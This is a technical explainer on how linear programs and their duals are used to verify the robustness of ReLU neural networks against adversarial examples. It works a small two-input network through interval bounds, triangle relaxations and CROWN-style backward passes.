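# Linear programs in neural network verification and adversarial defenses: how they are used and where they break down

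## What has to be proved, and what a linear program is

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters the image by an amount too small to notice. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) describes these adversarial examples as inputs that look the same as normal ones but that an attacker has tuned to fool the classifier. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove, for a given network and input, that no such alteration exists. Much of the field relies on linear programming, a branch of optimisation developed in the 1930s and 1940s. A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Neural networks are not linear, so LPs do not match them exactly, and much research has gone into dealing with the mismatch.

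### The network and the property

Most of this work concerns feedforward ReLU networks. Such a network takes a list of numbers as input, passes it through its layers in order and outputs one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Each layer computes weighted sums, z = Wx + b, where x is the layer's input, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each sum separately, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The number z that enters a ReLU is called its pre-activation.

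Here is a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and it computes:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2)
- y = h1 + h2

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5, which is true because y ranges over exactly [0, 2]. The question is whether a given method can prove this, and how much work it takes.

For an image classifier, the property to be proved usually concerns a small neighbourhood of one input. The most common measure of a change's size is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. If this norm is at most ε, the perturbation radius, each pixel can move up or down by up to ε independently of the others, so the permitted inputs fill a box around the original. Each side of the box is a linear inequality, so an LP can represent the box exactly, whereas it can only approximate a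 round neighbourhood. The network is locally robust at the input if it assigns the same class to every point in the box.

Because the property is local, a proof for one image gives no information about the next. Wong and Kolter also point out that a network can be perfectly robust around an image it misclassifies. For this reason, *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) defines robustness only around inputs that the network classifies correctly.

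Researchers turn robustness into an optimisation problem by using the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness as the condition that the smallest margin, over all permitted inputs and all rivals, is positive. Checking this takes one minimisation per rival, so a classifier of the ten digits needs nine. In the small network, let y be the score of a rival class, and let the correct class have the constant score 2.5. The margin is then 2.5 − y, and its true minimum for the input (0, 0) with ε = 1 is 0.5.

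### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The standard way to look for an adversarial example is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. The attacker picks a starting point in the box and computes how the margin responds to a small change in each coordinate. The attacker then takes a step in the direction that lowers the margin and moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the edge. After repeating this many times, the attacker checks whether the class has changed. If it has, the altered input proves that the network is not robust there.

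If the attack finds no counterexample, the attacker knows only that this search failed. Take the false claim that y never exceeds 1.5 in the small network, and start the search at (−0.5, 0). Both pre-activations equal −0.5, so both ReLUs output zero, and y is constant around that point. The gradient is therefore zero and PGD never moves, although y reaches 2 at (1, 0). A quarter of the input square is flat in this way, and a few random restarts would let the attack succeed. For a network with thousands of neurons, nobody knows in advance how many restarts are enough. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes attacks as giving only a heuristic upper bound on a model's robustness.

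Past failures support this worry. Wong and Kolter recount that distillation, an early defence, was effective until Carlini and Wagner broke it. They add that attackers broke many of the defences in papers at what was then the latest ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, before the review period was over. All of these defences had survived the attacks that existed when they were proposed.

A verifier, by contrast, is an algorithm that tries to prove the property. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define soundness and completeness for a verifier that can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" for every property that holds. Szász and colleagues point out that a PGD attack that returns "true" whenever it finds no adversarial input is therefore complete, because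 it can't find one where none exists, but it is not sound. An algorithm that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless.

Terminology varies between papers, as Szász and colleagues warn, but "complete verifier" usually means a sound method that, given enough time, settles every property with a proof or a counterexample. Sound but incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes return no answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes a proof as 1, a counterexample as −1 and an inconclusive run as 0. An inconclusive run is not evidence that the network is fragile. Incomplete verifiers can still be useful, and Wong and Kolter propose using theirs to detect suspicious inputs. It flags some harmless images but misses no adversarial example within the stated radius.

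### Linear programs and their duals

Every constraint of an LP is a linear equality or inequality. The points that satisfy all the constraints are called feasible points. If the set of feasible points is bounded, it forms a polytope, a shape with flat faces such as a polygon or a cube. If the polytope contains any points, the LP's best value occurs at at least one of its corners.

For example, maximise 2a + 3b subject to

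- a + b ≤ 4
- a + 3b ≤ 6
- a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

The feasible points form a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2). The objective takes the values 0, 8, 9 and 6 there, so the maximum is 9.

We can also bound the maximum without finding it. Adding the first two constraints gives 2a + 4b ≤ 10. Since b is not negative, 2a + 3b is at most 2a + 4b, so it cannot exceed 10 at any feasible point. Scaling the constraints by other multipliers before adding them gives other bounds. One and a half times the first constraint plus half the second gives 2a + 3b ≤ 6 + 3 = 9, and 9 is the exact maximum.

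The search for the best multipliers is itself an LP, the dual problem. In this case it minimises 4p + 6q over non-negative multipliers p and q with p + q ≥ 2 and p + 3q ≥ 3, so that the combined constraint covers both terms of the objective. Weak duality is the theorem that every feasible point of the dual gives a valid bound on the original LP: an upper bound if the original is a maximisation, a lower bound if it is a minimisation. (Strong duality adds that the best such bound equals the optimum, provided an optimum exists.)

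Weak duality is very useful in verification because a proof needs only a positive lower bound on the margin. Any feasible multipliers that give such a bound are enough, even if they are a poor guess, so the LP does not have to be solved to optimality. In the example above, the crude bound of 10 already proves that 2a + 3b never exceeds 11.

LPs are also easy to solve compared with most optimisation problems. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves from corner to corner along the edges of the polytope and is fast on most practical problems, though Klee and Minty constructed LPs on which it takes exponentially many steps. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that LPs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which includes the number of bits in the coefficients. Whether the number of arithmetic steps had to depend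 on those bits remained an open question until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released an algorithm in which it does not. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports this strongly polynomial algorithm and a second result from the same day, that on some polytopes the shortest route along the edges between two corners is longer than any polynomial in the dimension and the number of faces. A simplex method that moves only from corner to corner along edges therefore cannot run in polynomial time on every LP.

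Neither result changes much for network verification. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, considers the practical relevance of the edge-path result limited, because the smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10^19) and working simplex codes use perturbations and other tricks that the corner-to-corner model leaves out. A single LP was already tractable in theory, and networks are hard to verify because they are not LPs.

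### Why a network is not a linear program

Everything in the verification problem for a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs. The input box is a list of linear inequalities, the weighted sums are linear equalities, and the margin is a linear function of the last layer.

The feasible set of an LP is always convex, because if two points satisfy a linear inequality, so does every point on the line segment between them. The graph of a ReLU, the set of pairs (z, h) with h = max(0, z), is not convex when z can take both signs. For example, (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are on the graph, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) is not, because the ReLU of 0 is 0. Any set of linear inequalities that allows every pair on the graph must therefore also allow some pairs that are not on it.

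The graph consists of two linear pieces, though. If a ReLU is on, then z ≥ 0 and h = z. If it is off, then z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Fixing every ReLU as on or off therefore makes the whole network linear, and adding the sign conditions to the constraints gives an ordinary LP. The small network has four such on/off combinations.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Added constraints | Formula for y | Largest y |
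|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every input belongs to at least one of the four cases, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. This method is complete and would work on any ReLU network given enough time.

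Solving a separate LP for every case usually takes too long. A ReLU needs two cases only if it is unstable, meaning that its pre-activation can be negative or positive within the input box. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2^n LPs, or fewer if no input produces some of the combinations. Fifty unstable neurons can give about 10^15 LPs, which would take more than 35,000 years at a millisecond each. A cleverer method can skip most of the cases on most networks, but probably no method is fast on all networks. Salman and colleagues cite the result that exact verification is NP-complete, and Mao and colleagues call the computation of exact robustness coNP-hard. The labels differ because the first applies to deciding whether a counterexample exists and the second to deciding whether none does.

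Many verifiers therefore split only some of the neurons, or divide the input region, and compute a sound but inexact bound for each piece, as *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes. How well this works depends on how tight the bounds are and how much computation they take.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least computation of the bounding methods in common use, and some researchers also use it when they train networks. It computes a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, layer by layer. The upper bound on a weighted sum uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. The lower bound on the sum does the reverse. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the input's lower and upper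 bounds gives the bounds on its output. IBP takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

On the small network the steps are:

1. Both inputs lie in [−1, 1].
2. z1 = x1 + x2 lies between −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 + 1 = 2.
3. z2 = x1 − x2 lies between −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 − (−1) = 2.
4. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2].
5. y = h1 + h2 lies in [0, 4].

The bound is sound, since [0, 4] contains the true range [0, 2]. But 4 is more than 2.5, so the proof fails. IBP proves only that the margin, 2.5 − y, is at least −1.5, when it is actually at least 0.5. The correct output is therefore "unknown", even though the property is true.

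Every interval up to the fourth step is exact, and z1 and z2 can each reach 2. The error comes in at the last step, where IBP adds the two maxima as though a single input could produce both. In fact, z1 = 2 requires the input (1, 1), while z2 = 2 requires (1, −1). Mao and colleagues make the general point that IBP ignores the interdependency between neurons. The pairs (z1, z2) that the network can produce fill a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), while IBP allows the whole square around it, which has twice the area. The bound of 4 comes from the pair (2, 2), a corner of the square that lies well outside the diamond.

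Splitting the input box into smaller boxes tightens the IBP bound. If x2 is confined to an interval of width w, the bound on y falls to 2 + w, so four strips of width 0.5 lower it to 2.5, which is just enough for the proof. This is practical with two inputs, only one of which needs splitting, but a small greyscale image of a digit has 784 inputs, and splitting each into four would produce 4^784 boxes.

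## Replacing each ReLU by linear inequalities

An LP can capture the dependence between h1 and h2 that interval bounds ignore, but it needs a linear description of each ReLU. It can find adversarial examples when each ReLU's graph is restricted to one of its two linear pieces, and it can prove that there are none when each graph is enlarged to a convex set.

### Keeping one linear piece

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) keep only one of the two linear pieces of each ReLU's graph. They run the network on the original image, note which ReLUs are on and which are off, and require each to stay that way. The network is linear on the inputs that meet this requirement, so an LP can find the nearest such input at which a rival class overtakes the original one. To save time, they try only the rival with the second-highest score.

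Any adversarial example that this LP finds is real, apart from rounding to whole pixel values. But a closer one may exist where some ReLU has switched, so the method can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example and never underestimates it. On the small network, it can miss the same violation that PGD missed. If the search for a y above 1.5 starts at (−0.5, 0), the LP keeps both ReLUs off, so y stays at zero.

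The method worked well as an attack. Bastani and colleagues tested it on LeNet, a network that classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and allowed changes of up to 20 grey levels out of 255. The LP found adversarial examples for 7.15% of the test images, compared with 1.32% for an older attack. Retraining LeNet on the older attack's examples lowered that attack's success rate to 0.99% but the LP's only to 6.97%, so the network had mostly learned to resist the older attack in particular.

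### The triangle

To prove robustness, an LP has to allow everything that the network can do. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. Over that range the ReLU's graph consists of two line segments, a flat one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its three sides give three inequalities:

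- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The boundary of the last inequality is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). No other linear inequality in z and h can improve on these three, because any that holds on the whole ReLU graph also holds at the triangle's three corners, and therefore everywhere in the triangle.

A stable neuron needs no relaxation because the LP can encode it exactly. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and the LP can use h = z, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off and the LP can use h = 0. These equalities have to replace the triangle, because its upper inequality can exclude a stable neuron's true output. With l = 1 and u = 3, for example, it would require h ≤ 0 at z = 1, where the true output is 1.

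For an unstable neuron, the triangle's area roughly measures how loose the LP relaxation is. The triangle has base −l and height u, so its area is −l·u/2. A neuron with bounds [−2, 2] has a triangle of area 2. One with bounds [−0.5, 3.5], an equally wide range, has a triangle of area only 0.875, because it is active over most of that range. Halving both bounds divides the area by four, which is one reason the relaxation works better at small perturbation radii. Another reason is that fewer neurons are unstable at those radii.

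### The small network: a bound of 3

Both pre-activations in the small network lie in [−2, 2], so the upper inequality for each ReLU is h ≤ 2(z + 2)/4, which simplifies to h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two inequalities gives

y = h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2,

because z1 + z2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This beats the interval bound of 4. The improvement comes from the cancellation of x2, which pushes one pre-activation up exactly as far as it pushes the other down.

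The LP cannot do better than 3, because it has a feasible point at which y equals 3:

| | x1, x2 | z1, z2 | h1, h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP optimum | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 |
| Real network at the same input | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |

The pair z = 1, h = 1.5 satisfies all three inequalities, but a ReLU that receives 1 outputs 1. The pair lies on the upper side of the triangle, three quarters of the way from (−2, 0) to (2, 2). The LP therefore allows a weighted average of two states that the neuron cannot be in at the same time.

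The other optimal points, one for every value of x2, all have x1 = 1. The real network outputs exactly 2 whenever x1 = 1, so no input produces any of them.

The LP gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, 2.5 − y. Interval bounds gave −1.5, and the true minimum is 0.5. The LP halves the error, but the property is still unproved because the bound is negative.

### The full LP

The same construction works for a network of any depth. Let x be the original input and h⁽⁰⁾ the perturbed one, and number the hidden layers from 1 to K. To compare the correct class c with a rival r, minimise the margin s_c − s_r subject to:

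1. x_j − ε ≤ h_j⁽⁰⁾ ≤ x_j + ε for every input coordinate j
2. z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for every hidden layer k
3. h = z for every neuron with l ≥ 0
4. h = 0 for every neuron with u ≤ 0
5. h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for every unstable neuron
6. s = W⁽ᴷ⁺¹⁾h⁽ᴷ⁾ + b⁽ᴷ⁺¹⁾ for the final scores

If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, that adds two more linear inequalities per pixel.

Minimising the correct score minus the highest rival score takes one LP for each rival class, because the highest rival score is a maximum of several scores, which makes the problem as a whole nonlinear.

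When the real network runs on any permitted input, the values of its neurons satisfy every constraint in each LP. They form a feasible point, and the objective at that point is the true margin over the corresponding rival. The LP's minimum is therefore no higher than the true margin at any permitted input. If the minimum is positive for every rival, all the margins are positive everywhere in the box, and the network is robust there.

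If the optimum for some rival is zero or negative, the LP has a feasible point at which the rival ties or wins. The network may be unable to produce that point, as in the small example. One can run the network on the input part of the LP's solution, which takes almost no compute. If the network misclassifies that input, it is a counterexample; otherwise, a counterexample may or may not exist elsewhere.

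### Max pooling and other layers

Many image classifiers contain layers other than weighted sums and ReLUs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that convolutions, average pooling, shortcut connections and, after training, batch normalisation are linear. An LP can therefore include them as equalities. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid need different bounding lines from those used for ReLUs.

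Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, is not linear. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives a relaxation for it. If the inputs are c1, …, cm with lower bounds l1, …, lm, the output d satisfies:

- d ≥ ci for every i
- d ≤ (c1 + … + cm) − (l1 + … + lm) + max(l1, …, lm)

For the upper inequality, suppose the largest input is cj, so d = cj. Every other input is at least its own lower bound, so the sum of the inputs is at least d plus all the lower bounds except lj. Replacing lj by the largest lower bound can only weaken the inequality, and makes the formula valid whichever input is largest.

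Ehlers calls these max-pooling constraints the tightest linear constraints possible, while Salman and colleagues say that they are not optimal. The claims differ because Ehlers uses only lower bounds on the inputs, and adding upper bounds allows a tighter relaxation. For example, a ReLU is the maximum of z and the constant 0, so Ehlers's max-pooling formula gives h ≤ z − l when the ReLU is unstable. The triangle relaxation also uses the upper bound u, and it multiplies the right-hand side by u/(u − l), which is less than 1. In the small network, this tightens the bound from h ≤ z + 2 to h ≤ z/2 + 1.

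Bounds on the inputs can also simplify the maximum. Tjeng and colleagues drop any input whose upper bound is no higher than the largest lower bound among the inputs. If only one input is left, the output equals that input and the relaxation is exact.

### Where l and u come from

Constructing the triangle requires l and u. Interval arithmetic gives their exact values in the first hidden layer, because the input coordinates vary independently. In later layers, the bounds it gives are usually loose.

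LPs give tighter bounds. To bound a neuron in the second layer, the verifier builds an LP for the part of the network up to that neuron, with triangles for the unstable neurons in the first layer. It solves this LP twice, to minimise and then maximise the neuron's pre-activation. Once it has bounds for the whole second layer, it uses them to build that layer's triangles and moves on to the third. Salman and colleagues compute the bounds for every hidden layer this way before solving the final LPs for the rival classes.

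Errors build up because a loose bound in an early layer loosens the bounds in later layers. Suppose the small network had one more neuron, h3 = max(0, y − 2.5). Since y never exceeds 2, h3 is always 0. But the LP's upper bound on y is 3, so the neuron gets the bounds l = −2.5 and u = 0.5. It therefore counts as unstable, and the relaxation lets h3 rise to 0.5.

Interval bounds would make the relaxation even looser here. They allow y to reach 4, so the new neuron would have u = 1.5 and its triangle would have three times the area. h3 could then reach 1.125 even in an LP whose other constraints keep y at or below 3.

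Ehlers extends the same LPs with the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet, then recomputes the bounds. The new bounds can be tighter because they only have to hold for inputs that could violate the property, not for every input.

On the small network, this is enough to finish the proof:

1. A counterexample needs y > 2.5. Since y ≤ x1 + 2, it also needs x1 > 0.5.
2. With x1 above 0.5 and x2 between −1 and 1, both z1 and z2 are above −0.5. The lower bound l rises from −2 to −0.5, while u stays at 2.
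3. The new upper inequality for each ReLU is h ≤ 2(z + 0.5)/2.5 = 0.8z + 0.4.
4. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4.

This contradicts y > 2.5, so no counterexample exists. One round of tightening is not always enough, and each extra round requires solving two more LPs per neuron.

Ehlers built this into an exact solver called Planet. It searches through on/off choices for the ReLUs and uses the LP to discard partial choices that cannot lead to a counterexample. He compared it with two general-purpose solvers on 500 problems about a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Those solvers were too slow to be practical until he gave them the relaxation's inequalities as extra constraints. With these, the commercial solver Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most problems.

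### What the bounds cost

The LPs are worth solving only if they give much better bounds than intervals do, and in deep networks the difference can be enormous. Wong and Kolter give an example with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons, random weights and ε = 0.05:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 1.81 to 1.85 | −1.33 to −1.29 |
| Interval bounds | −11.68 to 13.47 | −16.36 to 11.48 |

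The first output always exceeds the second by at least 3.1, but the interval bounds guarantee only that it is at most 23 lower. The convex relaxation stayed close to the true range in this case but became much weaker when Wong and Kolter raised ε to 0.25.

The drawback is the number of LPs. One of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 4,804 ReLUs, with 3,136 in the first layer, 1,568 in the second and 100 in the third. Interval bounds are exact for the first layer, so only the other 1,668 neurons need LPs. At two LPs per neuron, plus nine for the rival classes, a single image requires 3,345 LPs. Their larger MNIST network has 48,064 ReLUs, so two LPs for every neuron would come to 96,128.

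The LPs also get bigger in deeper layers, because the LP for a neuron includes all the layers before it. Salman and colleagues measured longer solving times for these layers. Many machines can solve the LPs for one layer in parallel, but they can't start on a layer until the previous one is finished.

For a network with 10,000 neurons, Salman and colleagues assume about ten seconds per LP and estimate that verifying ten images would take one machine around 11 days. They count one LP per neuron, so computing both the upper and lower bounds would take about 23 days. Computing both bounds for the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set would take more than 60 years. They ran their experiments on a cluster of 1,000 machines and note that practical networks can have millions of neurons.

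An LP can take far less than ten seconds to solve. Tjeng and colleagues computed LP bounds on the network with 4,804 ReLUs in 7.66 seconds per image, or a few milliseconds per LP. Their case was favourable because a training method based on the LP's dual had produced the network, and on average only about 121 of its ReLUs could be unstable at ε = 0.1. A network with the same architecture but different training had about 546 such ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues also used the exact equalities for stable neurons, whereas Salman and colleagues did not exploit stability in their LPs.

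Tjeng and colleagues cut the 7.66 seconds to 3.44 by computing interval bounds first, then solving LPs only for the neurons that those bounds did not prove stable. The LP can already describe a stable neuron exactly, so tightening its bounds would gain nothing. This saves a lot of work when most neurons are clearly on or off, but much less in a deep network whose interval bounds are as loose as those in Wong and Kolter's example, because nearly every neuron in the later layers then looks unstable.

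Verifiers still use LPs for this purpose. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes how current verifiers tighten the bounds on a network's neurons before splitting a problem into cases, either with LPs or by passing linear bounds through the layers. A verifier that splits many times has to repeat this work for the new cases, so the amount of computation each bound takes matters even more.

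Wong and Kolter wanted to compute bounds during training for every image and every rival class, and judged standard LP methods impractical for this. Instead, they used weak duality and constructed a feasible point of the dual problem without running an LP solver.

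## Computing the bounds without an LP solver

The bound y ≤ 3 on the small network came from adding two triangle inequalities and then using x1 ≤ 1. The multipliers in that calculation, 1 for each of the three inequalities, are a solution to the LP's dual problem, found without an LP solver. Wong and Kolter showed how to do the same for any ReLU network. One backward pass through the layers produces a feasible point of the dual, which gives a valid bound on the margin. This pass takes about as much computation as running the network once.

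### The backward pass

The margin is a linear function of the network's scores. The backward pass rewrites it in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only the input is left. For a layer of weighted sums this is exact, because we can substitute z = Wh + b. A ReLU needs an inequality instead. Suppose the function contains a term a·h, where h is the output of an unstable neuron with pre-activation z. To get a lower bound on the margin, we replace this term with a linear function of z that is never larger.

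- If a is negative, this takes an upper bound on h. The triangle has only one, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).
- If a is positive, it takes a lower bound on h. The triangle has two, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and any weighted average of them also holds. We can therefore use h ≥ αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The slopes are the only free choice in the whole procedure, with one for each unstable neuron.

Wong and Kolter derived this from the dual problem, which has three multipliers per unstable neuron, one for each side of the triangle. At an optimum, a multiplier can be non-zero only if its inequality holds with equality. A point with z strictly between l and u can't lie on the upper side and a lower side at once, so either the upper multiplier is zero or both lower ones are. When the upper multiplier is zero, the later layers determine the sum of the two lower multipliers, and α is the fraction of that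 sum assigned to h ≥ z.

To state their Theorem 1, take a network with K hidden layers, an original input x and a perturbation radius ε. Let c be the vector with 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere, so that c·s is the margin. Then compute these coefficients:

1. Start with a⁽ᴷ⁺¹⁾ = c, the coefficients on the scores.
2. For k = K, K − 1, …, 0, compute â⁽ᵏ⁾ = (W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)ᵀa⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, the coefficients on the outputs of layer k. Layer 0 is the input.
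3. For each neuron in a hidden layer, turn the coefficient â on its output into a coefficient a on its pre-activation:
   - a = 0 if the neuron is always off
   - a = â if it is always on
   - a = αâ if it is unstable and â ≥ 0
   - a = âu/(u − l) if it is unstable and â < 0

The bound is

J(α) = Σ b⁽ᵏ⁾·a⁽ᵏ⁾ + x·â⁽⁰⁾ − ε‖â⁽⁰⁾‖₁ + Σ l·|a|.

The first sum runs over the layers 1 to K + 1 and collects the constants b. The next two terms give the lowest value of the linear function over the input box, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values: the worst perturbation moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the function. The last sum runs over the unstable neurons with negative a. It comes from the constant in the triangle's upper inequality, and each of its terms is negative because l is. (Wong and Kolter use the opposite sign for the coefficients, which changes nothing else.)

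By the theorem, maximising J over all slopes in [0, 1] is the dual of the triangle LP. Every choice of slopes therefore gives a valid lower bound on the margin, and the best choice gives the LP's value. Wong and Kolter call the procedure a dual network because it is almost the same as backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients. Both multiply by the transposed weights, pass coefficients through neurons that are on and block them at neurons that are off. The procedure differs from backpropagation only in how it treats unstable neurons.

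### The dual on the small network

To bound y from above, minimise −y:

1. The coefficients on h1 and h2 are both −1.
2. Both are negative, so each neuron uses its upper inequality, which has slope u/(u − l) = 2/4 = 1/2. The coefficients on z1 and z2 are −1/2. Each neuron also adds l·|a| = −2 · 1/2 = −1 to the bound.
3. The coefficient on x1 is −1/2 − 1/2 = −1, and the coefficient on x2 is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0.
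4. The original input is (0, 0) and ε is 1, so J = 0 − 1 − 2 = −3.

Therefore y is at most 3, which is the LP's value. No α appeared in the calculation, so choosing different slopes could not improve the result.

The lower bound on y does depend on the slopes. The coefficients on h1 and h2 are now both 1, so the coefficients on z1 and z2 are α1 and α2. The coefficients on the inputs are then α1 + α2 and α1 − α2. The bound is J = −|α1 + α2| − |α1 − α2|, which equals −2 times the larger slope.

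| Both slopes | Linear bound | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | y ≥ 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | y ≥ x1 | −1 |
| 1 | y ≥ 2·x1 | −2 |

The true minimum is 0, so α = 0 gives the exact lower bound. Wong and Kolter set every α to u/(u − l), the slope of the upper inequality, instead of optimising the slopes. Here that slope is 1/2, which gives a lower bound of −1. This is worse than the interval lower bound of 0, although their upper bound of 3 is better than the interval upper bound of 4. A verifier can compute both kinds of bound and keep the better one at each end.

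### Bounds for the hidden neurons

The backward pass needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and the same procedure can compute them. It can bound any linear function of a layer's values, so one can start it at a single neuron instead of at the margin. Wong and Kolter do this layer by layer:

1. In the first hidden layer, compute l and u exactly. Each neuron's pre-activation at the original input can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.
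2. Use these bounds to sort the layer's neurons into on, off and unstable, and compute the slope u/(u − l) for each unstable one.
3. For each neuron in the next layer, pass its weights backward to the input. The lower bound follows from J with c = 1 for that neuron, and the upper bound from J with c = −1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every hidden layer has bounds.

Setting every α to u/(u − l) saves a lot of computation. Each neuron then multiplies its coefficient by the same number whatever the coefficient's sign, so the backward pass is a linear map. One can store the product of all the layers so far, extend it one layer at a time, and use it for both the lower and upper bounds.

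This step is still the most computationally demanding part of the method. The stored product needs one row for every input coordinate, plus one for every unstable neuron, because the last sum in J depends on the sign of each coefficient. The calculation is manageable for MNIST digit images, which have 784 coordinates, but Wong and Kolter judged it completely infeasible for ImageNet photographs, which networks usually process as about 150,000 numbers each.

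### Which slope to use

Other researchers arrived at the same calculation without duality. They bounded each ReLU with one line above its graph and one below, then substituted these lines layer by layer. Salman and colleagues showed that these methods and the dual ones fit in one framework and differ mainly in their choice of the lower line.

Fast-Lin and DeepZ, both from 2018, give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, so the region between them is a parallelogram. Wong and Kolter choose α the same way. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) let the slopes differ, and Salman and colleagues report that these two methods verify more than Fast-Lin and DeepZ do. The usual rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 if it is smaller, which minimises the area between the two lines.

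| Bounds on z | Area of the triangle | Area with equal slopes | Smallest area with two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| [−0.5, 3.5] | 0.875 | 1.75 | 1 |

Equal slopes always enclose twice the triangle's area. The adaptive rule comes close to the triangle's area when a neuron is nearly always on or nearly always off. When l and u are equally far from zero, as in the small network, the rule gains nothing because every slope gives the same area. The bounds on y still range from −2 to 0 depending on the slope.

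The area is an unreliable guide because the best slope depends on the function that the verifier is bounding. For example, f(x) = max(0, x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, so its minimum for x between −1 and 1 is 0. Replacing the ReLU by αx gives the lower bound (α − 1/2)x, whose lowest value is −|α − 1/2|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives −0.5, while the parallelogram's slope of 1/2 gives the exact minimum. For the lower bound of y, however, α = 0 gives a tighter result than the parallelogram.

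*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as variables and optimises them, a method that later papers call α-CROWN. The method computes the bound, differentiates it with respect to every slope α, takes a step that raises the bound, and moves any slope outside [0, 1] back to the nearest endpoint. This is the same kind of search as a PGD attack, but stopping it too early still gives a valid, though weaker, bound, while an attack that stops too early may miss a counterexample.

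With l and u fixed, the best slopes give exactly the LP's value. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly reach it only when their rules happen to pick those slopes. α-CROWN can reach it in principle, but Xu and colleagues point out that gradient steps may not find the best slopes. In a deep network, the slopes of successive layers multiply one another, so the search can get stuck in a way that an LP solver cannot. The equality with the LP no longer holds when a verifier splits neurons into on and off cases, because the LP can use the sign conditions to constrain the other neurons, while this form of the backward pass ignores them.

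Even with optimal slopes, α-CROWN's relaxation is not exact. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining error to the intervals. Within one layer, α-CROWN's lines are as tight as possible for the whole box of pre-activations between l and u, but the network can usually reach only part of that box. In the small network, the upper lines have to hold at (z1, z2) = (2, 2), a corner of the box that no input reaches, so the upper bound on y stays at 3.

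### How optimised slopes can beat an LP

An LP solver takes l and u as fixed inputs, because making them variables would introduce products of unknowns and the problem would no longer be linear. α-CROWN computes l and u with backward passes that have their own slopes, so it can also use the gradient of the final bound to adjust the slopes in earlier layers and shrink the intervals. Xu and colleagues found that this can produce a better bound than the LP's.

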